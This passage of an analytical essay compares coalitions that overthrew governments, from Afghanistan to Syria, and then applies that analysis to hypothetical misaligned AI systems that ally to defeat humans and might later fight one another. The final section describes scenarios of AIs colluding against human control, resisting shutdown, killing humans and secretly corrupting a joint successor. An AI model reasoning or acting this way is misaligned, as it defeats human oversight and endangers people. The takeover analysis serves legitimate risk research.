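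The allies still did not merge their armies or agree on a strategy. Each had its own foreign patron, and according to Human Rights Watch, the patrons' competing interests helped keep the allies apart. When Malik let the Taliban into Mazar-e Sharif in May 1997, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised them as Afghanistan's government within days. The Taliban then tried to disarm the city's Hazaras, who rose against them. Malik's forces killed some 3,000 Taliban prisoners. In August 1998 the Taliban recaptured the city and massacred at least 2,000 people, most of them Hazara civilians.

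By mid-2001 the Taliban held 90–95% of the country. Massoud was confined mainly to the mountainous northeast and had lost every large airfield. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) offers an explanation for why such a war can continue. It compared pairs of governments and rebel groups and found support for the idea that strong rebels tend to bring short wars and concessions. Weak rebels can fight for much longer if they operate in remote areas, where the government can't destroy them but has little reason to offer them anything. This explanation fits Massoud after 1998 far better than Hekmatyar in 1992, who was strong, sat at the edge of the capital and received large concessions, but the war continued.

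The war ended only after al-Qaeda assassinated Massoud on 9 September 2001 and attacked the United States two days later. American air power then helped Massoud's allies drive the Taliban from Kabul in November.

### Foreign support or the balance of forces?

The Taliban were almost certainly dominant by late 1998, but the war went on for three more years, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the lack of a dominant faction kept Afghanistan at war. Foreign supplies were a large part of the reason the war continued. Massoud's side earned only $7–10 million from mining and gems, and its officials admitted that taxes barely covered public services. In October 1998 officials in Kyrgyzstan stopped a train from Iran carrying tank shells, howitzers, rockets and mines for his forces. His representatives said they paid for Iranian weapons, but Human Rights Watch found this hard to believe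 given their income.

Diplomacy did not stop the supplies. In July 1999 Afghanistan's neighbours, Russia and the United States signed a declaration in Tashkent against arming any Afghan party. Fighting resumed almost at once, and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, accused some of the signatories of "paying lip service to their own stated intentions". The UN embargo of December 2000 applied only to the Taliban. The following spring, up to thirty trucks a day were crossing from Pakistan towards Jalalabad, at least some of them carrying ammunition.

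Foreign support explains the earlier war less well. Hekmatyar launched his great offensive of January 1994 because Dostum had just joined him, even though Pakistan, a major patron, was looking for a new partner. If foreign support alone had kept the war going, the fighting should have eased as Pakistan lost interest. This evidence is not conclusive, because Hekmatyar still had his old weapons and perhaps Saudi money, but the offensive came just after the alliance changed and did not follow any known increase in aid.

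The long, undecided war among the Hazara parties in the 1980s is a better test, because Human Rights Watch says Iran gave its Afghan clients little more than political and moral support in those years, though the CIA did report some Iranian weapons. Evenly matched factions could evidently keep a war going without a rich patron. But the Hazara parties fought mostly with light arms in the countryside, and their war did far less damage than foreign-made artillery did to Kabul.

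The two explanations overlap, since aid was one reason the factions were so evenly matched. Without Pakistan's support, Hekmatyar would probably have been a minor figure in 1992, and Massoud and Dostum would have had one fewer serious rival. Human Rights Watch goes too far in blaming the fighting of 1992–93 largely on seven foreign governments because none made a high-profile effort at a settlement. Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran did want a settlement and had pushed the leaders into the Islamabad Accord, but they also kept supplying their own clients in case it failed.

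## Other coalitions that overthrew a government

Foreign aid and the balance of forces were so closely connected in Afghanistan that its war alone can't show how much each mattered. Elsewhere, some governments have fallen to divided coalitions with fewer foreign backers, and others to coalitions with one strong member. The best-known statistical study found that civil wars are least likely to start again when rebels win them, which seems at first to contradict the general claim.

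### Do rebel victories bring peace?

Monica Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), counted how many of the civil wars fought since 1940 broke out again after they had ended.

| How the war ended | Wars | Started again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Toft also controlled for how deadly each war was and whether it was fought over identity or territory. She estimated that a rebel victory lowers the chance of another war by about 11 percentage points. But the result lost statistical significance when she added a measure of national income. She attributes this to missing income data for more than half the wars.

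The small number of cases is also a problem. If rebel victories and settlements were equally durable, a difference at least this large in favour of rebel victories would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. Moving one rebel victory into the "started again" column would raise that to 17%.

Afghanistan is an obvious candidate for moving. E-International Relations' *Negotiated Settlements of Civil Wars vs. Victories* went through Toft's data appendix and found Afghanistan among eight rebel victories since 1990, none of which she codes as having led to another war. (Eight successes are weak evidence in any case. If a quarter of all rebel victories failed, eight in a row would still succeed about 10% of the time.)

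Toft could have arrived at that coding in two ways. If she dates the Afghan victory to 1992, she must regard the fighting that followed as a separate war, not a recurrence. If she dates it to 1996 or later, she must treat April 1992 as an episode in a longer war, and the mujahideen's victory does not appear in her data. Either way, she does not count the four years of fighting that ruined Kabul as evidence against rebel victory.

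Her rule that a war has ended after five years without violence adds to the difficulty. Applied strictly, it would exclude every coalition whose members turned on each other within weeks of winning. She evidently made exceptions, since E-International Relations lists Angola among her cases of recurrence, although the 1994 agreement there broke down in 1998.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl repeated several studies of civil war and found that important results depended heavily on how researchers had coded the wars. One coding choice they discuss is whether to define a civil war as a conflict between particular groups or as a condition of a whole country. For someone living in Kabul, the war continued after April 1992, but under the general claim the fighting was a new war between groups that had just won the last one. Toft's figures measure how often an old war resumes, not how often the winners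 fight each other.

Toft explains the figures by arguing that rebels start without an army, a treasury or foreign recognition, so they have to become well organised and win popular support to defeat a government. After victory they can use the same organisation to govern, reward cooperation and punish revolt. She expects war to be less likely the more unified the new administration is.

The mujahideen may have differed from other victorious rebels because they won after Moscow cut off Najibullah's supplies, and so never had to build an organisation capable of defeating him. If most victorious rebels are more unified than the mujahideen were, their good average record of keeping the peace is no reason to expect divided victors to do the same.

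### What kind of victory?

Researchers' estimates of how often rebels win range from about 10% of civil wars since 1945 to as many as a third, according to Young and Florea (2025) in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*. They argue that the term "rebel victory" covers very different outcomes, and propose separating these by how much of a threat the defeated regime still poses, how far foreign powers made the victory possible, and how fragmented the rebels are.

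Only the last of these concerns dominance directly, but the others affect it. A foreign army can win a war for rebels who have no agreed leader and could not have won alone. A surviving enemy can keep the victors together. Young and Florea mention fellow political scientist Philip Martin's argument that severe threats push victorious leaders to share power with their field commanders and give those commanders less chance to build their own strongholds. In April 1992 the mujahideen faced no such threat, because Najibullah's army had joined them.

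Young and Florea illustrate their scheme with two rebel victories in the Central African Republic. In March 2003 François Bozizé, a former army chief, seized the capital, Bangui, with help from Chad. He was the clear leader of his side and ruled for ten years. But he had recruited many of his men in Chad and never met their demands for payment. Some of his former fighters joined the revolts that broke out in the north from 2005.

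The rebels who overthrew President François Bozizé of the Central African Republic called themselves Séléka, which means "alliance" in Sango, the national language. Several northern groups formed the alliance in 2012, and fighters from Chad and Sudan joined them. They took Bangui, the capital, in March 2013 and made Michel Djotodia president. Djotodia could not stop them from looting and killing, and his order dissolving the alliance that September had little effect. In December, local militias known as anti-balaka, which included soldiers from Bozizé's old army, attacked Bangui. French troops intervened, and Djotodia resigned in January 2014.

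Séléka is a good example of a fragmented victor that could not govern, but not of victors who fought one another for the capital. Its main war was with the anti-balaka. The most serious fighting between its own factions began in 2016, long after they had lost Bangui, and was over territory and trade routes.

### Kabul in 1992, 1996, 2001 and 2021

Kabul fell to new rulers four times in thirty years, so these takeovers can be compared within the same country and, in one case, with most of the same factions.

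The Taliban were far more united in 1996 than the mujahideen had been in 1992. They did not fight among themselves over Kabul, although their war with Massoud continued. They won again in August 2021, as American forces were leaving. This time the government's army dissolved, and within weeks the Taliban overran Massoud's old base in the Panjshir valley, where his son was leading the resistance. There were signs of rivalry between Taliban leaders in Kandahar and those in Kabul, and in 2022 the Taliban put down a revolt by one of their few Hazara commanders, but they did not split into warring parties.

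The 2001 victory is the most informative of the four because the winners were largely the factions of 1992. Massoud's successor Fahim, Dostum, Khalili, Sayyaf and Ismail Khan all had armed men, and none could have ruled Afghanistan alone. Rabbani, who had refused to step down for anyone in the 1990s, was back in the presidential palace by late November. In December he handed power to Hamid Karzai, who had no army of his own.

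Unlike in 1992, the United States had just won the war from the air and could punish anyone who restarted it. It also paid many of the commanders, and an international force of about 5,000 soldiers patrolled the capital. Nobody shelled Kabul, but the victors still fought in the provinces. Dostum's men clashed repeatedly with those of Atta, Jamiat's commander in the north, and a battle in Herat in March 2004 killed Ismail Khan's son.

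This seems to strongly support Walter's argument that an outside guarantor can make a settlement hold, but several other things had also changed. Hekmatyar was in exile with few troops. Fahim's men had entered Kabul ahead of their allies and held the defence, interior and foreign ministries, so Massoud's old network was closer to dominating the capital than it had been in 1992. The Taliban had survived across the Pakistani border, which gave the factions a common enemy. The factions had also seen how much they lost in their last war. Foreign enforcement was probably the most important of these differences, because Rabbani's departure is hard to explain without it, but the comparison can't isolate its effect.

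### When the enforcer goes home

A foreign army also put Uganda's victors in power in 1979. Idi Amin's troops had invaded Tanzania the previous autumn, and the Tanzanian army drove them back and marched on Kampala, the Ugandan capital. In March 1979, at a conference in the Tanzanian town of Moshi, more than twenty groups of Ugandan exiles formed the Uganda National Liberation Front. Kampala fell on 11 April. The front's leaders removed their first president, Yusuf Lule, after 68 days, and the Ugandan army's political leaders removed the second, Godfrey Binaisa, in May 1980.

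None of these quarrels led to a war for the city while Tanzania had thousands of soldiers in the country. But many Ugandans did not see Tanzania as neutral, because its president, Julius Nyerere, was a friend of Milton Obote, whom Amin had overthrown in 1971. Obote won a disputed election in December 1980. Two months later Yoweri Museveni, who had been the front's defence minister, began a guerrilla war, and Lule's followers soon joined him. The last Tanzanian troops left in 1981. By the estimates Toft gives, the war killed between 100,000 and 300,000 people before Museveni's National Resistance Army took Kampala in January 1986.

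Toft's main example of a successful victory is Museveni's. His movement had a cohesive leadership and turned its wartime committees into organs of government. It offered senior posts to leaders of other parties and took in soldiers from the armies it had beaten. The contrast with 1979 fits the claim about dominance well. Yet new rebellions began in the north within months, and one of the groups that emerged there, the Lord's Resistance Army, fought the government for about twenty years. As with the Taliban in 1996, the victory of one strong organisation did not settle its conflict with people outside it.

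In Libya, the outside power left much sooner. NATO aircraft helped hundreds of local militias defeat Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, and NATO ended its air campaign eleven days after his death in October. No militia could control the country. The strongest came from individual towns, above all Misrata on the coast and Zintan in the western mountains, and the militias from both towns kept forces in the capital, Tripoli. The transitional government put the militias on its payroll but did not gain command of them.

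Libya had no dominant faction after Gaddafi's overthrow, but this alone did not plunge it into war. The country held a fairly peaceful election in July 2012 and avoided a general civil war until the middle of 2014. That May, General Khalifa Haftar, who had joined the revolt against Gaddafi, launched a campaign against Islamist militias in the eastern city of Benghazi. In July, Misrata's forces and their allies attacked the Zintani militias that held Tripoli's airport, and the fighting wrecked the airport. Two rival governments emerged. A deal in December 2015 only partly reunited them, and Haftar besieged Tripoli from April 2019 until Turkey helped to drive him back the following year.

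Oil money may explain the delay. Libya's oil income went through the central bank, which paid salaries to fighters on all sides, so a militia could get its share without capturing the capital. The arrangement became less secure in 2013, when armed men surrounded government ministries and pressured parliament into barring many former officials from public office. Groups that had accepted a weak government now had reason to fear that it would become hostile to them. This resembles the commitment problem in Kabul, but in Libya the fear took more than two years to develop.

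### Ethiopia and Eritrea

Two well-organised rebel armies overthrew Ethiopia's military ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, in May 1991. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF) took Asmara, the Eritrean capital. The Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Democratic Front (EPRDF), a coalition built and led by the Tigrayan People's Liberation Front, took Addis Ababa four days later.

Each army controlled its own capital, but neither dominated the other. By Krause's one-third standard, the winning alliance had two significant members. They kept the peace because the EPLF wanted Eritrea to leave Ethiopia, while the EPRDF wanted to govern the rest of the country and was willing to let Eritrea go. Eritreans voted overwhelmingly for independence in April 1993.

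Within Ethiopia, the EPRDF's advantage was large enough to discourage most challengers. It replaced Mengistu's army with its own. The Oromo Liberation Front, which claimed to represent the country's largest ethnic group, joined the transitional government in 1991 and left in June 1992. Its fighters then fought the EPRDF, which defeated their main force within weeks, though a small insurgency lasted for decades.

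Partition kept the former allies at peace for seven years, until a clash around the border town of Badme in May 1998 grew into a conventional war. It killed tens of thousands of soldiers before the two governments made peace in December 2000. Even so, such a long peace between two equal victors is a serious exception to the general claim. The Afghan parties could not have copied the arrangement easily, because Jamiat and Hezb-e Islami both wanted Kabul, though Wahdat and Junbish might have accepted regional autonomy.

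### Syria

The rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024 had a leading group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist organisation that had broken with al-Qaeda in 2016. It planned the offensive and took Aleppo, Hama and Homs in less than two weeks. Its dominance was less obvious before the offensive than it seemed a month later. The Syrian National Army, a loose collection of factions backed by Turkey, nominally had more fighters. The Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), which the United States supported, held most of the northeast. Rebels from the south entered Damascus before HTS did.

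HTS was stronger mainly because it was better organised. It had spent years defeating or absorbing its rivals in the northwestern province of Idlib, much as Ismail Khan had removed his competitors around Herat, and it ran its own administration there. On 29 January 2025 faction leaders met in Damascus, named the head of HTS, Ahmed al-Sharaa, as president and announced that their groups would dissolve into a new army. Many groups joined as whole units under their old commanders, so the merger was at first partly in name only. Turkey supported the new government, so the factions it had paid had little reason to resist.

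The SDF did not attend the meeting. In March 2025 its commander agreed to bring it into the state by the end of the year, but the two sides then argued over whether its fighters would join individually or keep their own formations. In January 2026 the government attacked. Many of the SDF's Arab fighters changed sides, and the SDF lost Raqqa and the main oilfields within days. The United States had come to favour integration and did not defend its old partner. On 30 January the SDF accepted an agreement to place its remaining fighters in brigades of the Syrian army.

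Severe violence also occurred away from these negotiations. In March 2025 Assad loyalists ambushed government forces on the coast, and government troops and allied fighters then massacred members of Assad's Alawite minority. United Nations investigators put the dead at about 1,400, most of them civilians. In July more than a thousand people died in the southern province of Suwayda, where government forces intervened in fighting between Bedouin tribesmen and members of the Druze minority. Some of the Druze factions had risen against Assad the previous December, and after the battle they kept most of the province out of the government's control.

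Syria therefore fits the claim only with qualifications. The victors did not fight one another for Damascus, and the government's war with the SDF was short and one-sided, as expected when one side is much stronger. However, the SDF had not been part of the coalition that took the capital, and Washington's change of policy contributed a good deal to its defeat. The discipline that allowed HTS to absorb other commanders did not prevent the massacres, and some of the worst offenders were factions that had only recently joined the army. The first years after a victory are also weak evidence, since Libya's victors went more than two years before fighting a general war.

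### Comparing the cases

| Victory | Dominant member? | Outside enforcer | War among the victors inside the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda 1979 | No | Tanzania, until 1981 | Yes, after 22 months; lasted five years |
| Ethiopia 1991 | The EPRDF, except in Eritrea | None | A brief revolt in 1992, then a small insurgency |
| Afghanistan 1992 | No | None | Yes, at once; lasted over four years |
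| Afghanistan 1996 | The Taliban | None | No; war with the losing side until 2001 |
| Afghanistan 2001 | No | The United States and an international force | Local clashes only |
| Central African Republic 2003 | Bozizé | Chad and a small regional force | Some former fighters joined later revolts |
| Libya 2011 | No | None after NATO left | Yes, after more than two years; on and off until 2020 |
| Central African Republic 2013 | No | France, from December 2013, then the UN | Yes, mainly from 2016, after losing power |
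| Afghanistan 2021 | The Taliban | None | A small revolt in 2022 |
| Syria 2024 | HTS | None; Turkey backed the new government | Short campaigns against the SDF and in Suwayda |

Four of the five coalitions without a dominant member ended in war among the victors, and the exception, in 2001, had a powerful enforcer. None of the five coalitions with a dominant member had a comparable war, although several faced rebellions or committed massacres.

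But only the Afghan victors, in 1992, began fighting over the capital as they entered it. In the other divided cases, the victors waited between almost two years and about three and a half. The lack of a dominant faction may make war likely over several years, but it does not explain why war began at once in Kabul. Two plausible reasons are the parties' old feuds and the fact that Hekmatyar had an army on the edge of the city when his enemy was already inside.

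Foreign help complicates the pattern. Outsiders did much of the fighting in Uganda in 1979 and Libya in 2011, while the EPRDF and Museveni's army beat governments largely by their own strength. An army that can win that way is probably already united and stronger than its allies. Dominance and peace might therefore both result from the way the rebels won. If so, installing a dominant leader over a divided coalition would do less for peace than one would expect from the table.

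### Cases that fit badly

In Algeria, the National Liberation Front had destroyed or absorbed its main rivals before independence from France in July 1962, and Krause treats it as a dominant group. Its leaders fought one another that summer. An army that had spent the war in Tunisia and Morocco supported Ahmed Ben Bella and marched on Algiers against guerrilla commanders from inside the country. Hundreds of people died, possibly more than a thousand. The front's dominance over other organisations had not prevented this split, but the fighting ended in September because the army from across the border was much stronger than the guerrillas.

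Laurent Kabila's victory in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, shows the danger of relying on a foreign army. Kabila could easily have seemed dominant when he took the capital, Kinshasa, in May 1997, because he had no serious rival among the Zairean rebels, but Rwanda's army had done much of the fighting. He ordered the Rwandans to leave in July 1998, and within days Rwanda backed a new rebellion against him, which became one of the deadliest wars of the period. Rwanda and Uganda, which had both helped Kabila to power, later fought each other in the Congolese city of Kisangani.

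Conflicts among Somalia's rebels took different courses in the capital and the north. After President Siad Barre fled in January 1991, two wings of the rebel movement that had taken Mogadishu quarrelled over the presidency. From November they shelled each other's districts for four months and killed thousands of people. In the north, another rebel movement declared the region independent as Somaliland. Clan militias there also fought each other in 1992, partly over the port of Berbera, but elders arranged a ceasefire and then a long conference that chose a new government in 1993. Fighting resumed from 1994 to 1996, and another conference followed.

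No foreign army guaranteed these settlements, and the new government was too weak to impose them. The elders had authority over the clans that supplied the fighters, and Somaliland had little foreign aid or recognition to fight over. Neither was true of Mogadishu. This suggests that divided victors can make peace without a guarantor when they have less to gain from controlling the state and someone outside the armed groups can restrain their followers, although in Somaliland this took two rounds of fighting.

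### How much can ten cases prove?

If the four wars were distributed at random among the ten victories, the chance that all four would follow victories by the five divided coalitions would be one in 42. The strength of this evidence depends on how we classify doubtful cases. If Ethiopia counts as divided, because the EPLF was as strong as the EPRDF, the chance rises to one in 14. If Syria also counts as divided, because HTS had fewer men than its rivals before the offensive, it rises to one in six.

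Both reclassifications are reasonable, and they seem odd mainly because we know that the EPRDF and HTS went on to control their capitals. To keep hindsight out of the classification, a researcher would have to measure each group's men, money and cohesion as they were before the capital fell, ideally without knowing the outcome. Cohesion is the hardest of these to measure, and it seems to have mattered most in Syria.

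The calculation also assumes a random sample, but these cases are far from random. Four of the ten come from Afghanistan, and two from the Central African Republic. Writers on victorious coalitions are also more likely to remember the ones that destroyed their countries. Suppose half of forty divided victories led to war. An author who remembered 90% of the wars but only 30% of the peaceful cases would list 18 wars and 6 peaceful outcomes, and the risk would appear to be 75% instead of 50%.

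A better test would start with a complete list of governments overthrown by armed coalitions, including the uneventful ones. Christia's 53 wars are not such a list, because she studied alliances during wars, not what happened after victory. It would also need to control for other influences. Young and Florea do not claim that their three conditions explain everything, and they suggest that later studies control for factors including the length and intensity of the war, post-war government and economic growth. With perhaps a few dozen victories to study, there may never be enough cases to separate the effects of all these factors.

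The existing cases suggest a serious risk of war within a few years when several evenly matched armies enter a capital that each of them wants and no outside force is willing to stay. The cases are too few and too selectively chosen to support a precise probability, and they give little help in predicting whether the war would start in the first week or the third year.

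## Would AI systems that had defeated humans fight one another?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have imagined a victory broadly like that of April 1992. Several AI systems, built by rival companies or countries, become more capable than people. Their goals differ, but each would do better if humans could no longer shut it down or retrain it. They work together until humans lose control, and none is strong enough to rule alone. The case is hypothetical, so the evidence consists of arguments, invented scenarios and a few experiments with much weaker systems.

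### What writers expect to happen next

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed story of a peaceful division. In one of its two endings, an American system, Agent-5, and a weaker Chinese one, DeepCent-2, have somewhat different goals but agree in 2028 to support each other against humans. The following year they persuade both governments to sign a treaty under which a single new system, Consensus-1, replaces them. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two AIs, although the governments think it will serve everyone. In mid-2030 it kills almost all humans with biological weapons.

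A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), involves three AI systems. Two are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with their builders' goals, and the third serves the United States. To avoid a war, the three agree to divide outer space 50/25/25 and build another Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. Humans are not defeated, but they permanently lose three-quarters of space. According to a note to the scenario, the deal could also plausibly have collapsed into world war, and the peaceful version was easier to model.

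These two stories are not independent predictions. The lead writer of the second took the idea of Consensus-1 from the first, and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on both.

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, also expects AIs to divide their gains fairly, and compares them with rival colonial powers that carved up other peoples' land. The idea of a joint successor is older than these scenarios. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, observed that two companies can cooperate by trading or merging, and suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

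Other writers expect war. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that war between advanced AIs is nearly certain, because one system that prefers to strike first is enough to make all the others fear an attack, and cooperation then collapses. The war would be silent and very short, with one survivor. But in this account the AIs would probably fight each other before they turned on humans, so it does not describe a war among victors. A reader's comment on Ruthenis's essay comes closer, comparing misaligned AIs to Germany and Japan in the Second World War, a coalition of necessity that would almost certainly have split if it had won.

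Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), considers a stalemate in which, for a significant time, no AI can destroy or control the others. Scott Alexander, writing on the blog Astral Codex Ten with Kokotajlo's help, imagines AI factions that deal with each other by treaty, as countries do, while humans are stuck in the middle of their power struggle.

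None of these authors argues from the Afghan war, and few say much about what would follow a joint victory. The argument below, which none of them has defended, applies the general claim about victorious coalitions to their scenarios.

### The argument from Kabul

1. The AI systems agree on removing human control and on little else.
2. No system is dominant after they win.
3. They cannot bind themselves to a division of what they have won.
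4. At least one of them prefers fighting to the best bargain it can get.
5. Nothing ends the fighting quickly or limits the damage.

The conclusion that a long and destructive war would follow depends on all five being true. Even if each had a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%.

### How much would they have in common?

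AIs from different developers might want things that are easy to divide. In the scenario by AI Futures Project, the two misaligned systems care little about Earth and willingly leave it to the third. Similarly, the victors in Ethiopia in 1991 kept the peace for seven years because one wanted Eritrea and the other wanted the rest, whereas Jamiat and Hezb-e Islami both wanted Kabul. But two systems that always wanted more resources would be rivals no matter how many stars there were to divide.

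Each AI faction might also be more united than the Afghan parties were. Alexander reports Kokotajlo's suggestion that all copies of one company's model could share the same basic values and act almost like a single organism. If so, no copy would ignore its leadership as Ismail Khan did, or sell its position as local commanders did. Each side's promises would then be easier to rely on, since its followers would keep the agreements its leader made.

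Whether the AIs fought one another would also depend partly on how they won. If they had to plan a takeover together in secret, they would probably succeed only if they could keep agreements with each other. The mujahideen never had to show they could do this, because Najibullah fell after Moscow stopped supplying him. AIs might not have to either. In Alexander's account, people hand over more and more of the economy and the armed forces because each country fears falling behind, and there may never be a revolt. AIs that gained power this way might never have made an agreement with each other.

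### Would none of them be dominant?

Wu gives several reasons to doubt the common expectation that the first system to become far more intelligent than humans would quickly overpower all the others. Rivals can learn of research through leaks or make the same discovery independently, and turning a discovery into power takes time. Scientists split the uranium atom in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Wu adds that resisting a leader usually takes less strength than ruling, an advantage Hekmatyar also had on the edge of Kabul.

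These are reasons to think that several systems could stay in contention, but they apply better to research at the slow pace of nuclear physics than to research done by AIs. *AI 2027* illustrates how quickly a modest lead could grow. Its American company is only a few months ahead in late 2027, but by 2028 its system is "wildly superintelligent" while the Chinese one is "mildly superhuman". The peace between the two systems is therefore weak evidence of how equals would behave, since the stronger one may have been close to dominance when they made their deal.

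*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future, suggests that humans are less likely to lose power if there are several. If that is right, a joint AI victory over humans is least likely when no AI is dominant.

### Inspecting code and building a successor

The Afghan agreements failed partly because of the commitment problem, and many writers think AIs could solve it. Ruthenis argues that AIs much more intelligent than people would learn to state their own values precisely and to check another system's values by examining its code. They could then design a successor whose values were a weighted sum of their own, with the weights setting each party's share, and hand it all their resources. No rivals would remain, so nobody would have to trust one.

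Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how the handover could be safe. Each side replaces its old systems with the new one in stages and monitors the other. If two equal sides do this at the same pace, and strength depends only on the number of chips, a side that breaks the treaty when they are 30% finished has 70% of its own chips left. It faces the 30% it has already handed over and all of its rival's chips. Its share of total strength has fallen from 50% to 35%, and it keeps falling as the handover proceeds.

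The Islamabad Accord, by contrast, required the parties to give their heavy weapons to a council of the same parties and set no order or deadline. Under the staged handover, a party that deliberately fell behind would gain nothing. Even if it had replaced none of its chips, it would face an equal force, because the chips its rival had handed over would be used to defend the treaty.

This all assumes that the successor is faithful. If the party that held back had also secretly corrupted the successor, the 30% would change sides, and the cheat would have 130 chips for every 70 of its rival's. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that each AI might try to sabotage the joint project, but expects them to succeed anyway, since humans sometimes keep international treaties. Ruthenis also thinks cryptography might help.

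Jonathan Paulson is more doubtful. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023), he compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Present systems consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody fully understands. They may also have no explicit utility function, a formula that assigns a value to every outcome. Wei Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) gives utility functions as an example of what merging AIs might combine. Paulson's objection is strong against early systems and weaker against AIs able to defeat humanity. But an AI could be good enough at hacking and weapons design to win before it understood other AIs well enough to make a safe deal with them.

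Less ambitious commitment devices exist. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways advanced AIs could bind themselves and describes practical problems with them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Crapis and colleagues, points out that people already use cryptographic commitments to coordinate software agents with real money at stake, though existing mechanisms have weaknesses in privacy and integrity, and mediators or users can manipulate them. A cryptographic contract can hold a deposit and pay it to the injured party, but it cannot transfer control of a power station or an army of robots unless the machinery is built to follow the contract.

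That is why Consensus-1, the successor in the AI Futures Project scenario, needs special chips that can run nothing else. The AIs estimate that making enough of them will take nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, while inspectors from several countries watch the data centres. Devices that check what each server is doing then replace these cruder measures, and the data centres gradually come back online. The treaty could fail at any time before the new chips are in place, and even then the AIs are not entirely sure that Consensus-1 will honour their bargain. If humans had already been defeated, there would be no third party to inspect the data centres, and each side would have to let its enemy's machines into its own.

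### When power shifts faster than a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, gives the best reason to worry about those months. He uses the same bargaining theory as Fearon, but writes about war between AIs and humans, not among AIs. An AI's abilities can improve quickly and in sudden jumps, especially if it helps to design its own improvements. Humans would therefore expect any AI they made a bargain with to become much stronger, and might attack while they still had a chance. Knowing this, the AI might attack first.

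Among AIs, both sides would be improving, so what matters is whether one improves faster. Suppose A and B are equal today, but both know that A will soon have a 90% chance of winning a war. As in one of Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of everything. Let everything they can divide today be worth 1 and everything they can divide later be worth *F*. If B fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 0.8 × (1 + *F*) = 0.4 + 0.4*F*.

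If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole of today's 1. Later, B can count only on what it could get by fighting from a weak position, which is 0.1 × 0.8 × *F*, or 0.08*F*. B therefore fights now if

0.4 + 0.4*F* > 1 + 0.08*F*, which means that *F* is greater than about 1.9.

A can secure peace with a generous transfer of resources today if the future is worth less than about twice the present, but no transfer is large enough when the future includes most of the resources in space. Rapid growth makes the commitment problem worse because it puts most of the resources at stake in the period when promises are hardest to enforce.

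However, uncertainty can help prevent fighting. Suppose *F* is 10 and each side is equally likely to pull ahead. Fighting now is worth 4.4 to each. Waiting is worth 0.5 today plus an even chance of 9.2 or 0.8 later, for an expected total of 5.5, so both should wait. The danger comes when one side learns that it is falling behind but could still win.

A working successor would remove this danger, since neither party would remain to outgrow the other. Goldstein's remedy for humans and AIs is to cap the growth of AI abilities. The treaty in the AI Futures Project scenario does the same, first with a ban on AI development and then with a "speed limit". But Goldstein observes that a deal about self-improvement is unusually hard to reach because it is also a deal about future power.

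Whether victorious AIs could bind themselves thus depends largely on timing. If they had designed and tested a joint successor before moving against humans, as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 effectively do, the argument from Kabul would probably fail at this step. If they won first and negotiated afterwards, they would face the same problem as the mujahideen, but power would shift much faster.

The AI Futures Project's scenario gives a reason for caution about the second case, because its two misaligned AIs cooperate at first only because neither can seize power alone. Each would do best to cooperate while that lasts and to betray the other as soon as it could win without help. During this period, the lack of a dominant member keeps the coalition together, but defeating the humans would remove much of their reason to cooperate.

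### Would fighting look better than a bad bargain?

War wastes resources, so even AIs that cannot fully trust each other have some reason to settle. They might also be better than Massoud and Hekmatyar at judging who would win. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would often disagree about who would win a war between them, because AI abilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and there would be no earlier war to judge by. Two AIs would understand each other's thinking better, but they would still lack a precedent, and each would still have reason to bluff.

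The more a war would destroy, the more two sides can disagree about their chances of winning and still settle. In Goldstein's model, if war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, some bargain satisfies both sides only when their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1/(1 − *d*). The estimates can add up to 125% if war would destroy 20% of the prize, but only to about 101% if it would destroy 1%. Two systems that each put their chances at 55% would settle in the first case and fight in the second.

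War could be a serious problem among AIs that care mainly about the distant future, because even wrecking every city on Earth might lose them only a tiny part of what they hoped to gain in space. In the AI Futures Project scenario, peace comes partly because one of the three AIs cares about human deaths and accepts less than its strength would justify. If misaligned AIs had defeated humans, perhaps no party to the negotiations would have that reason to compromise. But an AI that valued a secure half of the universe almost as much as the whole would have good reason not to risk a war.

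A. Nobody goes further and argues that attacking first is always the safest choice, because any rival might attack first. The essay cites the spread of nuclear weapons as a parallel, but nuclear powers have faced each other for decades without one launching a first strike. Attacking is safe only if it destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and A. Nobody accepts that an AI with hidden copies would be very hard to eliminate. The argument also treats the war as one between only two AIs. With three or more, an attacker that weakened itself by destroying one rival would be exposed to the others, which might combine against it as the Afghan factions did against whoever was ahead. The threat of such an alliance would deter some attacks, but shifting alliances could also keep a war going.

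### Experiments with existing systems

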